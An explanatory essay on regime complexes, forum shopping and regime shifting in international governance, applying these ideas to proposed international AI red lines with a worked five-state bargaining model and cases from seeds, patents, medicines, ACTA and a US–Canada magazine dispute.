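# Regime complexity and forum shopping in international AI governance

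## What are regime complexes, forum shopping and AI red lines?

International AI governance is the collection of treaties, declarations, summits and expert bodies through which states try to set common rules for artificial intelligence. The United Nations, the Council of Europe, the G7 and several other bodies have taken up some of the same questions, and none of them can overrule the rest. Political scientists have studied similar arrangements in trade, health and the environment since the early 2000s, and have described how governments take advantage of them. Their work is useful now because campaigners are asking governments to agree on a few absolute prohibitions for AI, which they call red lines, and governments that want such an agreement have to decide where to negotiate it.

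### Regimes and regime complexes

A *regime* is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept in one area of international policy. Older research studied regimes one at a time, usually with one treaty and one organisation at the centre. In 2004 Raustiala and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* that many subjects no longer fitted this model, and proposed the term *regime complex* for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy.

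Their case was seeds, or more exactly the genetic material in plants. For most of history governments treated this material as a common heritage, free to anyone who took the trouble to collect it. Commercial breeding and then genetic engineering raised its value, and companies and governments began to press for ownership. The rules that followed came out of at least five separate groups of agreements. Three of them, as they stood when Raustiala and Victor wrote, are enough to show the problem:

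- The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, which dates from 1994. It obliges members to protect new plant varieties, either with patents or with some other effective system of exclusive rights.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 gives each state sovereign rights over the genetic resources in its territory. Users are supposed to share the benefits fairly with the state that provided the material.
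- The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's food agency, is home to a seed treaty of November 2001 (Raustiala and Victor date it to 2002). It puts 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Anyone may draw on the pool, and those who sell products bred from it pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

Suppose a company wants to breed from a plant that grows wild in a tropical country. Under the biodiversity convention, the company needs the country's permission and owes the country a share of the proceeds. TRIPS requires governments to offer the company exclusive rights in the variety it produces. But if the plant belongs to a listed crop and the sample comes from the common pool, access is open and the payment goes to the fund rather than the country.

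Nobody has settled which of these rules takes priority. The WTO may carry more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but Raustiala and Victor point out that the two have equal status in international law. Lawyers have general principles for such conflicts (a later treaty prevails over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one), but these are often too vague to resolve a dispute.

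The WTO and the biodiversity convention have different rules but broadly the same members. Environment ministries dominated the biodiversity talks, trade ministries negotiated TRIPS, and agriculture ministries went to the FAO. A government's position on seeds therefore depended partly on which of its officials attended, so the same government could support incompatible positions in different forums.

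Alter and Meunier note in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that lawyers call this condition *fragmentation*. Here it means the division of authority over a subject among several institutions. Fragmentation is a matter of degree and is neither good nor bad in itself. A fragmented subject can still have a *focal institution*, the forum that most states treat as the main one. Institutions can also limit conflict through *deference*, when one accepts another's rules or authority on a matter that both could handle. Negotiators tried to write deference into a biosafety protocol to the biodiversity convention. They fought at length over a "savings clause" meant to leave WTO rules unaffected, and in 2004 lawyers were still debating whether such clauses work.

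### Four ways to use the overlap

A *forum* is any body, treaty process, summit series or bilateral channel in which states can make rules or commitments. When several forums could take up the same issue, states have options that a single regime would not give them.

*Forum shopping* means choosing, from the forums that could handle a matter, the one expected to give the result one prefers. In 1983 a group of developing countries, mostly Latin American, wanted all plant genetic resources, including varieties bred by companies, declared common heritage. They took the proposal to the FAO, which is open to all states and where developing countries dominated. The United States wanted stronger private rights and pursued them in the trade talks that created the WTO. Most developing countries disliked patents but badly wanted market access, and in those talks the United States could link the two.

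*Regime shifting* means moving rule-making on a subject from one existing forum to another in order to change the rules over time. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer developed the idea in 2004, in work on intellectual property. Alter and Meunier say that a forum shopper wants a favourable decision on a specific problem, while a regime shifter wants to change the wider system of rules and may shop for forums several times along the way. Developing countries did something like this with seeds. They could not get benefit-sharing into TRIPS, so they pursued it through the biodiversity convention and kept it under discussion there.

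The boundary between forum shopping and regime shifting is blurred in practice. Raustiala and Victor treat the American turn to the trade talks as forum shopping, while Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, use it as their clearest example of regime shifting. The two readings are compatible, since the United States was forum shopping when it chose the trade talks, and the lasting transfer of patent rule-making that followed was a regime shift.

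Morse and Keohane added a further option, *competitive regime creation*, which means founding a new institution to challenge the rules or standing of an existing one. They expect it when a dissatisfied coalition has no established forum it can readily turn to. The founders can then admit only like-minded states or write voting rules that suit them. The example closest to seeds is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, the biosafety protocol already mentioned. Morse and Keohane say developing countries led the negotiations because they wanted to keep their freedom to regulate genetically modified organisms after the WTO was created. The example is imperfect because the protocol grew out of an existing convention.

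Raustiala and Victor coined the term *strategic inconsistency* for deliberately creating a conflicting rule in one forum to weaken or reinterpret a rule in another. Unintended conflicts do not count. International gene banks, for instance, had always given samples to breeders freely, and the biodiversity convention's sovereignty rule cast doubt on that practice. States needed about a decade to resolve the problem, but Raustiala and Victor do not present the conflict as deliberate. They do see deliberate inconsistency in the 1983 FAO declaration, and in passages of the biodiversity convention that could be read as placing patents below environmental and development goals.

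The 1983 declaration was not legally binding, and eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations. By 1991 the developing countries had themselves dropped its central principle, because they had come to see wild plants as a national asset they could sell. Raustiala and Victor call the declaration largely a symbolic victory. For the tactic in general, they claim only that a glaring conflict between two sets of rules forces the subject onto the agenda of later talks.

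These four labels describe what governments can attempt but give little indication of how often they attempt it. Alter and Meunier report that Christina Davis, a fellow contributor who studies trade, suspects that real opportunities to shop among forums may be rarer than scholars imagine.

### What makes one forum different from another

Governments would have no reason to shop if every forum gave the same answer. Five features account for much of the difference.

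A forum's membership determines which states have a say in its rules. The FAO and the UN Environment Programme, which hosted the biodiversity talks, were easy to join. The WTO was hard to join, and a country that wanted its trade benefits also had to accept its patent rules. Even a forum with wide membership can lack an important state. The United States, which had the leading biotechnology firms, did not ratify the biodiversity convention, partly because it opposed the benefit-sharing provisions. A state whose conduct matters to a rule but which stays outside it is called a *holdout*.

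A forum's decision rule determines how many states it takes to pass or block a text. In the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN's patent and copyright agency, each country has one vote, and in the 1980s developing countries there resisted American demands for stronger patents. Other forums use a *consensus rule*, adopting a text only if no participating state objects. Consensus protects the default, which is whatever happens if no decision is made. Morse and Keohane describe a case in which the UN Security Council changed the default. A committee of its members kept a list of people under sanctions for links to al-Qaida, and until 2011 it needed consensus to remove a name, so a single objector could keep someone listed. The Council then ruled that if an independent Ombudsperson recommended removal, the committee would need consensus to keep the person listed, so a single member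 in favour of removal could prevail. In treaty talks the default is usually no new rule, which favours states that are content without one.

Forums also differ in legal force. The 1983 declaration was not binding. The biodiversity convention is a treaty, but it had little effect on the movement of genetic material. TRIPS is also a treaty, and a member that breaks it can face a case in the WTO's dispute settlement system. For a government deciding where to take a proposal, whether a forum has such a system may matter more than whether the text is formally binding.

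Negotiations over seeds suggest that broad forums tend to produce vague agreements, while narrow ones tend to produce either a clear agreement or none. The trade talks covered so many topics, under such a public deadline, that no government could easily hold up everything over seeds. The negotiators therefore settled on wording loose enough for everybody and put off the disagreement to a later review. The FAO's commission on plant genetic resources dealt with seeds alone. It could change course quickly when the main countries agreed, as it did in 1991, but it was largely inactive when they disagreed later in the decade.

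The last feature is access for companies and campaigners. Non-governmental organisations could take part in the biodiversity talks but were largely shut out of the trade talks. Drug and entertainment companies influenced the trade talks by lobbying their own governments, which then put intellectual property on the agenda.

### AI red lines

An *AI red line* is a proposed ban on a specified AI use, behaviour or capability that would apply regardless of the expected benefits. The phrase was in use before it became a campaign slogan. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an appeal to governments from March of that year.

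The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* made the term prominent. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and robustly enforced. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch. The campaign later counted over 300 people and 90 organisations, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

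The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses no particular list, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It sorts the examples into two groups. Limits on use concern what people may do with AI. They would, for example, bar governments from handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine or using AI for mass surveillance. Limits on behaviour or capability concern what a system itself does or can do. One example would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

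Limits on use and limits on capability would bind different people and need different checks. A limit on use applies mainly to whoever operates the system, often an army or a police force, and an inspector would look for evidence of what they did with it. A limit on capability applies to the developer, perhaps before anyone has used the system, and an inspector would have to test the model or watch its development. Some proposals combine the two. The campaign's example on persuasion would prohibit deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations, so a regulator would have to establish both the capability and the use.

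Some of the precedents the campaign cites are not red lines in the strict sense. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to define thresholds at which risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company that believes its safeguards are adequate can pass such a threshold and keep its promise. A red line has no such exception, so governments are less willing to accept one, and a breach is harder to excuse.

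### Two questions about overlap

The organisers of the campaign for a single set of limits acknowledge that AI has no single global authority, and they planned from the start to work through a regime complex. The route they suggested for 2026 ran through at least eight forums, from the G7 and the BRICS group to a UN scientific panel. It could end in either a General Assembly resolution, which would involve every UN member, or a joint statement by a coalition of willing governments, which would start treaty talks without waiting for the rest.

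Because AI forums overlap, states that support a red line may propose it in the forum most likely to adopt it. Opponents can do the same with a weaker text, or insist that the matter belongs in a forum where they can block it.

Overlap between forums could help or hinder the adoption of red lines. Alter and Meunier found effects in both directions across the fields they surveyed, and drew no general law from them. They expect overlap to make little difference where governments broadly agree on a problem and its solution, because states will coordinate the rules. Where preferences diverge, states block attempts to clarify the rules and each follows the version it prefers. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the lowest common denominator, which even rival powers can accept. If they are right, the number of forums should hardly matter. But if governments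 agree only on the general wording, and disagree about who must stop doing what and who may verify it, the choice of forum could decide whether a red line binds anyone.

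## Why do states change forums, and which states can?

A government that changes forums may lose a weak rule in one without gaining a stronger rule in another. It has to weigh the rule it expects from each forum, the effort and money needed to move, the chance that other states will follow, and what it will be left with if the talks fail.

Suppose a government wants to prohibit AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. It belongs to a large forum that works by consensus, and expects it to produce a vague text. A smaller group might adopt a real prohibition, but the government would have to find diplomats and technical experts for a second set of talks and persuade others to do the same. Some of them may be content with the vague text. If too few join, the government can return to the large forum having lost little, unless its departure ended the talks there, in which case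 it has lost the vague text as well.

Morse and Keohane argue that dissatisfied states can successfully challenge an institution only if they can credibly threaten to use another forum that would serve their interests, whether it already exists or they could found it. If the threat is credible, the existing institution will normally adapt to avoid losing authority. States carry out the threat mainly when other members think they are bluffing, or when someone with a veto blocks the change anyway. The forum changes on record probably understate how much having an alternative matters, because a successful threat produces no new treaty.

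*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp 2020) notes that a state may shift an issue to a toothless forum to placate its constituents rather than to get a better rule. Opponents of a rule also choose forums. In trade, *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) argues that lobby groups and governments on both sides seek the set of rules that favours them. WTO rules restrict coercive tactics outside the WTO, which steers the hardest issues into it while governments settle the easier ones elsewhere. Judging forums by their success rates is therefore risky, because a forum with a poor record may have had the hardest issues.

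### Most states stay where they are

The discussion so far has assumed that a government surveys all its options, which real governments rarely do, according to *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013). The book describes a sequence of increasingly ambitious steps: a state can use the institution that already handles a subject, select another existing one, change an institution's basic rules, or create a new institution.

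Use is the ordinary case. A new virus goes to the World Health Organization and a global security threat usually goes to the UN Security Council, with little argument. Selection (their term for forum shopping) arises when several institutions could handle an issue. A North American trade dispute, for example, could go to either the WTO or the regional trade agreement. Change means revising higher-order rules. Members of the European Union change it when they amend its treaties, but only use it when they agree on a regulation. Creation is rare and most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis, as when states founded NATO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) around the end of the Second World War.

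The order of the steps matters because of how governments search. Jupille and colleagues assume *bounded rationality*, which means that governments have limited information and foresight. In their account, governments start from the existing arrangement, look further only if it falls below some minimum, and take the first option that is good enough. A fully rational state would instead imagine every final outcome and work backwards from the best one. If governments search in the bounded way, continued use should be the most common choice, even where a better institution is possible.

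When governments do create a new forum, the process tends to be slow. Merchants in Egypt were calling for an international system to settle trade disputes by the mid-nineteenth century. The leading trading nations negotiated at length, and the Mixed Courts of Egypt opened only in 1876. The courts were needed despite the long delay, and by the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year.

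This is discouraging for supporters of a strict rule. A forum that produces a mildly useful declaration every year may be good enough for most of its members, who will then see no reason to look for one that could produce a ban. But limited foresight can also help. Jupille and colleagues point out that governments may bargain less hard over a rule when they cannot predict who will gain from it.

Their account is hard to test because nobody can observe a government's minimum directly. If an analyst infers from a state's staying that it was satisfied, that satisfaction can't also explain why it stayed. The theory can be tested when there is separate evidence that a state was dissatisfied before it moved, such as a record of complaints or failed proposals.

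### Why precedent matters

Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied the narrower choice of whether a country with a trade complaint against a regional partner files it under their regional agreement, at the WTO, or not at all. Busch argues that the complainant considers both where it expects the most favourable ruling and where the resulting precedent will be most useful in future. A WTO precedent bears on all of the complainant's trade relations, not just those covered by the regional agreement.

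A country that objects to a neighbour's food labelling rule may be able to complain at the WTO or in a regional forum. If many other countries have similar rules, a WTO win would help against all of them. If the complainant itself applies a similar rule to food from outside the region, others could use a WTO win against it, so a regional ruling is safer. If it also applies its rule to its neighbours, it may prefer no ruling.

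Busch's model is about litigation, but the same consideration plausibly applies to negotiated texts, because diplomats carry agreed language from one forum to another. A state that could accept a prohibition among five allies may resist it if it expects the same words to appear in a UN treaty. The same expectation may lead a state that wants a general ban to accept a small forum.

### A worked example with five states

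In a hypothetical example, five states are negotiating how strict a rule should be, on a scale where 0 is the present position of no rule. Their ideal levels are 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. Each state accepts any rule that is at least as close to its ideal as 0 is. The state that wants 1 will therefore accept up to 2, and the state that wants 3 will accept up to 6. The other three would accept rules stricter than any of the five wants.

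Under a consensus rule, the most reluctant state sets the limit, so the five states can adopt at most 2. If the other four leave and form a club (a smaller group that makes rules for its own members), they can adopt up to 6, and the reluctant state becomes a holdout.

Whether the club does better than consensus depends on the share of regulated activity, *h*, that takes place in the holdout. A simple score is the strictness of the rule times the share of activity it covers. The consensus rule has a strictness of 2 and covers everything, so it scores 2. The club's rule has a strictness of 6 but doesn't cover the holdout, so it scores 6(1 − *h*), which is more than 2 only when *h* is below two thirds. The club scores 5.4 if the holdout has a tenth of the activity and 0.6 if it has nine tenths.

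Both rules are upper limits, at which the most reluctant member gains nothing by agreeing. If each group instead settled on the rule its most reluctant member likes best, the rules would be 1 and 3, and the threshold would still be two thirds.

Shrinking the club further does not always help. Without the state that wants 3, the remaining three could agree on 8. But if the first holdout has a fifth of the activity, dropping the second state improves the score only if that state has less than a fifth. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth versus depth, because an agreement usually gains either members or demanding rules at the expense of the other.

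The state that wants 8 has to decide whether to leave before it knows if the others will follow. The consensus rule of 2 is six points from its ideal, the club's rule of 6 is two points away, and having no rule counts as eight points away. Suppose its departure would end the consensus talks, and the club will form with probability *p*. If the state leaves, its expected distance from its ideal is 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Leaving is therefore better than staying if *p* is above one third. If moving is itself as bad for the state as one more point of distance, *p* has to be above one half.

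An attempt is much safer if the rule of 2 remains available after a failure, but the state that wants 3 would then rather have that consensus text than join the club, because 2 is one point from its ideal and the club's rule of 6 is three points away. To attract that state, the club would have to lower its rule to 4, which would beat consensus only if *h* were below one half. Opponents of a strict rule therefore have a reason to keep a weak text on offer in another forum.

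All of this assumes that the activity stays where it is, but AI developers might respond to a strict rule by moving work to the holdout. If a fraction *m* of the club's activity moves, the club's score falls to 6(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*). A club that starts with half of the activity loses its advantage over consensus once a third of its share moves. The table gives the club's score under different assumptions. Consensus scores 2 in every case.

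| Holdout's initial share (*h*) | Club rule of 6, nothing moves | Club rule of 6, a quarter of the club's activity moves | Club rule of 4, nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.2 |

Relocation probably depends on strictness too. If each point of strictness drove away a tenth of the club's activity, a rule of 5 would score slightly higher than a stricter rule of 6.

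The simple product treats a rule of 6 that covers a third of the activity as equal to a rule of 2 that covers all of it. This may be roughly acceptable for mass surveillance, since every population protected by a ban is a gain. It is a poor assumption for a system that could cause worldwide harm from a single laboratory, because a rule covering half the laboratories may remove much less than half the danger. The product also assumes that members obey the rule, and it leaves out payments or trade measures that might bring the holdout in. It also leaves out changes over time, such as a club's rule attracting new members later or hardening the holdout's opposition.

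### When a strict forum can keep its members

The five states were writing a new rule, but often several sets of rules already exist and a state only has to decide which of them to satisfy. *Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt 2018) models that choice. Each state has a preferred policy, which it would adopt if left alone, and each institution sets a minimum standard. A state that meets the standard receives a benefit, but if its preferred policy falls short, it also incurs a loss that grows with how far it has to move.

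If all the institutions offer the same benefit, a state that would have to change its policy goes to the least demanding one. Pratt's example is development banks, where a $20 million loan finances the same project whichever bank it comes from, so borrowers look for lenient conditions. The stricter banks then change no state's policy, because the only states that still meet their standards would have done so anyway.

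Surprisingly, the total amount of policy change need not fall. States in the middle stop adjusting, but some of the most reluctant states, which found the old standard too costly, now adjust enough to meet the weaker one. With states spread evenly along the scale, Pratt finds that the total falls only if the weakest standard is close to the bottom. (The calculation counts how many states adjust and ignores how far each one moves, so it may miss part of the loss.)

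Pratt shows that adding institutions can increase policy change, provided that the strictest one offers enough extra benefit. For example, some governments invite foreign observers to certify their elections. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has stricter standards than the Southern African Development Community, so its approval is a stronger signal. A government may accept the stricter standards to get that approval.

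Pratt also compared the two fields empirically and found that additional overlapping institutions were associated with deeper policy change in election monitoring but had no discernible effect in development finance. The development finance result is consistent with the model but is not evidence of a race to the bottom. For AI, the model implies that a strict forum would need to give its members something a lax one cannot, such as access to chips or markets.

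### Do powerful states benefit most?

Changing forums takes staff, allies and a tolerable alternative, and powerful states have more of all of these. Drezner (2009) argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* that overlap between regimes therefore strengthens powerful states. A single regime restrains a strong state partly because everyone knows the rules and can see a violation. With several regimes, the rules may conflict, and every state's sense of obligation weakens. When governments bring conflicting rules to a negotiation, the one better able to enforce its preference has the advantage.

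Keeping up with many forums also takes lawyers and technical experts, who are scarce in much of the developing world. Drezner notes that a poor country can hire a Western law firm, but that it is also short of the money to pay for one.

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire’s New Clothes*, go further and argue that powerful states work to keep international law fragmented. In their view, narrow agreements stop weaker states from building coalitions across several issues, where they could trade support on one for concessions on another. Unclear boundaries make it hard for international legal bodies to fit the rules back together. And because the fragmentation looks unplanned, nobody has to take responsibility for its faults. Drezner also quotes their point that a powerful state with several institutions to choose from need not commit irrevocably to any of them.

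Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, say that the need for other states' consent was never a major obstacle to dominant states, which could manipulate the scattered treaty regimes to their benefit. On this view, a formal right to refuse gives weak states little protection. For example, a small state's veto in a consensus forum is worth little if the others can settle the matter elsewhere and then press that state to accept the result.

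The argument about coalitions has exceptions, such as the trade talks in which the United States linked patents to market access. A broad agenda helps whichever state has the most to trade, so a weak state may be safer in a narrow forum. Powerful states also did not necessarily plan everything that benefits them. Benvenisti and Downs accept that fragmentation is partly an accidental result of forces such as globalisation.

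Laurence Helfer's work on regime shifting suggests that weaker states can use the same tactics. As Alter and Meunier summarise it, developing countries were outmanoeuvred over patents in the WTO, so they took the issue to bodies with other priorities, including the World Health Organization. They then used statements and rules from those bodies to negotiate exceptions in the WTO. Alter and Meunier think this secured more flexibility than American and European patent interests wanted. Drezner considers the gain on medicines short-lived, because the United States obstructed its implementation and wrote stricter terms into bilateral trade agreements.

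Morse and Keohane also think that weaker coalitions can challenge an institution, though they are more cautious than Helfer. They think state power does much to determine who has a credible alternative, and that a coalition of mostly weak states may manage only a symbolic challenge at first. In their example, the IMF approved three loans to apartheid South Africa in 1976, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution of disapproval that had no real prospect of changing the IMF's policy. The resolution may still have contributed to a shift of opinion in developed countries that led to restrictions on such loans, although many other things also turned opinion against apartheid.

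Challenging an institution can also help resolve a deadlock more directly, according to *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*. The challenge reduces the gains from cooperation in the short run, but the sacrifice involved shows that the dissatisfied states are serious. The two sides may then reach an accommodation that was not possible before. If this is right, a weak coalition that sacrifices a lot to set up a new forum may be more convincing than a great power that can do so easily.

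Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things as success. Drezner is mainly concerned with who can enforce and implement rules, and Helfer with who can get them rewritten. Weaker coalitions have their best chance when three conditions hold:

- A suitable forum already deals with the subject and gives every state one vote, so that the coalition does not have to pay for a new one or buy its way in.
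- The members agree among themselves and can stay together when a powerful state offers some of them a separate deal.
- They want something that a text can provide, such as an exception for themselves, a favourable interpretation or a public condemnation.

Drezner, and Benvenisti and Downs, are more likely to be right when success depends on money, enforcement, or a change in the powerful state's own conduct. A powerful state can also determine the final outcome if it can bargain with each coalition member separately after the vote.

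Even so, powerful states do not always get what they want alone. Morse and Keohane observe that such states often choose a multilateral forum when they could act unilaterally, because they want support, resources and legitimacy. NATO members, for example, used force against Serbia over Kosovo without a Security Council resolution, but they still acted through an alliance. Smaller states can ask for something in return when a powerful state needs their support.

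In the five-state example, one kind of power is the size of *h*. Even a strict rule agreed by a club of weaker states will achieve little if nearly all of the activity takes place in the holdout. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that the supply of computing power and machine-learning expertise was highly concentrated. Weaker states would therefore have particular trouble enforcing a limit on what advanced systems can do, because most of the developers would be outside their jurisdiction. They are better placed to agree on limits on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance by their own police, because each government already controls that conduct.

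## What happened in intellectual property, trade and climate?

Much of the theory of regime complexes came from attempts to explain how the United States moved patent rules into the trade talks, and what happened next. The other cases below come from trade disputes, biosafety and climate policy, where changing forums sometimes produced a strong rule but sometimes had little effect.

### How patents moved into the trade talks

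Until the mid-1980s, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) was the main forum for patents and copyright. Cihon and colleagues recount that rich states had once tried to push the subject onto WIPO to keep it out of the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which was friendlier to developing countries.

But developing countries had votes in WIPO too, and they used them to seek changes to the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on patents and trademarks. They wanted it to fit their own restrictions on patenting and to allow compulsory licences for drugs, which let a manufacturer make a patented product without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. Rich countries came to prevent any weakening of patents and ended up asking for stronger ones. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the result as an intractable stalemate, and by 1985 the talks had failed.

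The trade talks did not look much more promising. Makers of luxury goods had asked for an anti-counterfeiting agreement there in 1979 and got nothing, because they asked late and few governments supported them. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, told the heads of Pfizer and IBM that a deal would need Europe, Japan and Canada, and that European and Japanese companies were putting no pressure on their governments. The two executives telephoned or wrote to their counterparts, and thirteen large American companies formed a committee to campaign for an agreement. Film, music and book companies hesitated because they feared negotiators would trade away copyright. These companies agreed only on condition that the United States kept its power to punish individual countries.

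Congress had been building up that power for years. In 1984 it allowed retaliation against countries with weak intellectual property protection, even if they had broken no international rule. In 1988 it added a procedure called Special 301. Each year the Trade Representative had to name the worst offenders, open an investigation within 30 days, decide within six months whether to act, and begin any action within another 30 days.

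Brazil and India held out from 1986 to 1989, insisting that intellectual property belonged in WIPO. They assumed that if the trade talks failed, the WIPO rules would continue. Sell calls the outcome that follows a failed negotiation the *reversion point*, and argues that the United States changed it by investigating and sanctioning countries, including Brazil and India, during the talks.

Suppose a government rates the old WIPO rules at 0, the proposed trade agreement at −4 and American sanctions at −6. It would reject the agreement if failure meant going back to the WIPO rules, but accept it if failure meant sanctions, even though it would still prefer the old rules. In Sell's account, key developing countries finally agreed in the hope that a multilateral system would end the bilateral pressure.

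The resulting agreement, TRIPS, required WTO members to grant patents on medicines themselves. India and Brazil had granted patents only on the processes for making drugs, so their companies could copy a foreign drug by making it with a different process. A member that broke the rules could face trade sanctions. All but the least developed members had to have the required laws in place by 2005.

TRIPS has lasted. Rich countries' patent offices trained officials in developing countries, and Sell reports that some of the poorest states in Africa adopted some of the strictest rules in the world.

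Sell uses the case to argue that a country's bargaining strength depends on more than the size of its market. The American market was already huge in 1979, when the anti-counterfeiting proposal failed, but Congress had not yet created a routine way of threatening to close it. The comparison is imperfect because the 1979 proposal also came late and had little support from other rich states. Still, it suggests that a powerful state needs more than potential leverage to move a subject between forums.

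### The answer on medicines

Developing countries responded to TRIPS with the regime shifting described earlier. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* identifies four areas to which they and their allies moved intellectual property issues: biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights.

Health and human rights forums mattered most in the dispute over medicines. In 1999 the World Health Organization's member states asked it to study how trade agreements affected access to drugs. In 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights adopted a resolution on access to medicines during pandemics such as HIV/AIDS. Both steps gave governments agreed language to take back to the WTO, though neither changed anyone's obligations under TRIPS. Meanwhile, campaigners had made the price of AIDS drugs a public scandal, and in April 2001 a group of drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa's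 medicines law.

African governments then asked for a special WTO discussion of medicines. In November 2001, ministers meeting in Qatar adopted the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), usually called the Doha Declaration. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health". Each member could grant compulsory licences, choose the grounds for them, and decide what counted as a national emergency. The least developed members would not have to enforce drug patents until 2016, a date the WTO later moved to 2033.

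A compulsory licence is little use to a country with no drug factories, and TRIPS limited exports from countries that had them. The ministers asked for a solution to this problem by the end of 2002. Members agreed on one in August 2003, but the procedure was so cumbersome that only Rwanda imported medicines under it in its first ten years.

It is hard to say how much the other forums contributed. The AIDS epidemic would have put pressure on the WTO anyway, and the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001 had led American and Canadian officials to consider overriding a patent themselves. Helfer's account explains why developing countries arrived with a common position and prepared wording better than it explains why rich countries gave way.

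The South Centre (2021), a think tank owned by developing countries, found that over twenty years the declaration had advanced the use of TRIPS exceptions for public health. Drezner, by contrast, considered the gain short-lived. Both views can be right, because the declaration still stands and governments have used it, but some countries signed away part of the freedom it gave them.

### Bilateral deals and a failed club

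After the Doha Declaration, the United States sought stricter terms, known as *TRIPS-plus*, in trade agreements with one country or a few at a time, rather than trying to get the declaration revoked. According to Sell, many countries had accepted such terms even before the TRIPS negotiations ended. After Doha, the United States could also use them to limit choices that the declaration had affirmed. The 2003 agreement with Singapore, for example, allows compulsory licences mainly to correct anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use, or in an emergency, although WTO members had affirmed two years earlier that each of them could choose its own grounds.

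A WTO vote could not protect Singapore from that request, because Singapore was free to refuse and chose the trade deal. The coalition that held together in 2001 took no part in the negotiation. These agreements have lasted, although in 2007 Congress and the Bush administration softened the terms on medicines in some of the later deals.

Richer states also attempted competitive regime creation. Eleven parties, including the European Union, the United States and Japan, negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) outside both WIPO and the WTO. Brazil, China and India did not take part, so the parties did not have to bargain with the countries most likely to object.

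Their own citizens opposed it instead. Protesters feared that ACTA's vague text would restrict civil liberties, and a petition against it collected 2.8 million signatures. The European Parliament (2012) rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, the first time it had used its new power to reject an international trade agreement. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

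ACTA failed because a state is not a single decision-maker, although the five-state example earlier treated it as one. Any parliament that has to ratify a club's text can refuse, and negotiating the text in a small closed group may give legislators a reason to do so.

### Canada's magazines

A complainant can sometimes change forums without a new treaty by choosing between existing tribunals. Canada and the United States had this choice in the 1990s because both belonged to the WTO and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Gantz (1999), in *Dispute Settlement Under the NAFTA and the WTO*, explains that when a dispute arose under both sets of rules, NAFTA generally let the complainant choose.

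The dispute concerned *split-run* magazines, which carry the same articles as their home edition but different advertisements. Revenue from the home edition already covers the cost of the articles, so the publisher can sell the local advertising cheaply. Canada had banned imports of such magazines since the 1960s to protect its own publishers, whose profits were only about two per cent of revenue. Then Time Warner sent the contents of *Sports Illustrated* to a Canadian printer by satellite. The import ban did not apply because no magazine crossed the border, so Canada introduced an 80 per cent tax on advertising in split-runs.

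Canada had insisted on an exemption for cultural industries in its trade agreements with the United States. Lemieux and Jackson (1999) point out in *Cultural Exemptions in Canada's Major International Trade Agreements and Investment Relationships* that a country harmed by an exempt measure could retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. But the exempt measure could stay in place. The WTO's agreement on goods had no such exemption, apart from a provision on film quotas.

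The United States complained to the WTO in 1996. American officials said that a WTO ruling could influence many more countries, the kind of calculation Busch later modelled, and that NAFTA rulings were not binding. Scow (1998), in *The Sports Illustrated Canada Controversy*, thinks the real reason was to avoid NAFTA's cultural exemption. All of these reasons favoured the WTO, so the choice of forum doesn't show which one mattered most. One point in favour of Scow's explanation is that the United States had almost no case to bring under NAFTA, regardless of a NAFTA ruling's value as a precedent.

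In 1997 the WTO's panel and its Appellate Body found against the import ban, the tax and Canada's favourable postal rates for its own magazines. Canada responded with a bill restricting foreign publishers' sales of advertising services, which moved the dispute away from the rules on goods under which Canada had lost. The United States objected again, and the two governments settled in May 1999. Foreign publishers got limited access to the Canadian advertising market, with fuller access for those that set up businesses in Canada and published mostly Canadian content. In return, the United States promised not to challenge the amended bill at the WTO, under NAFTA or under its own trade law.

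The WTO ruling removed the original measures, and the two governments negotiated the final terms. Canada still kept some protection for its publishers.

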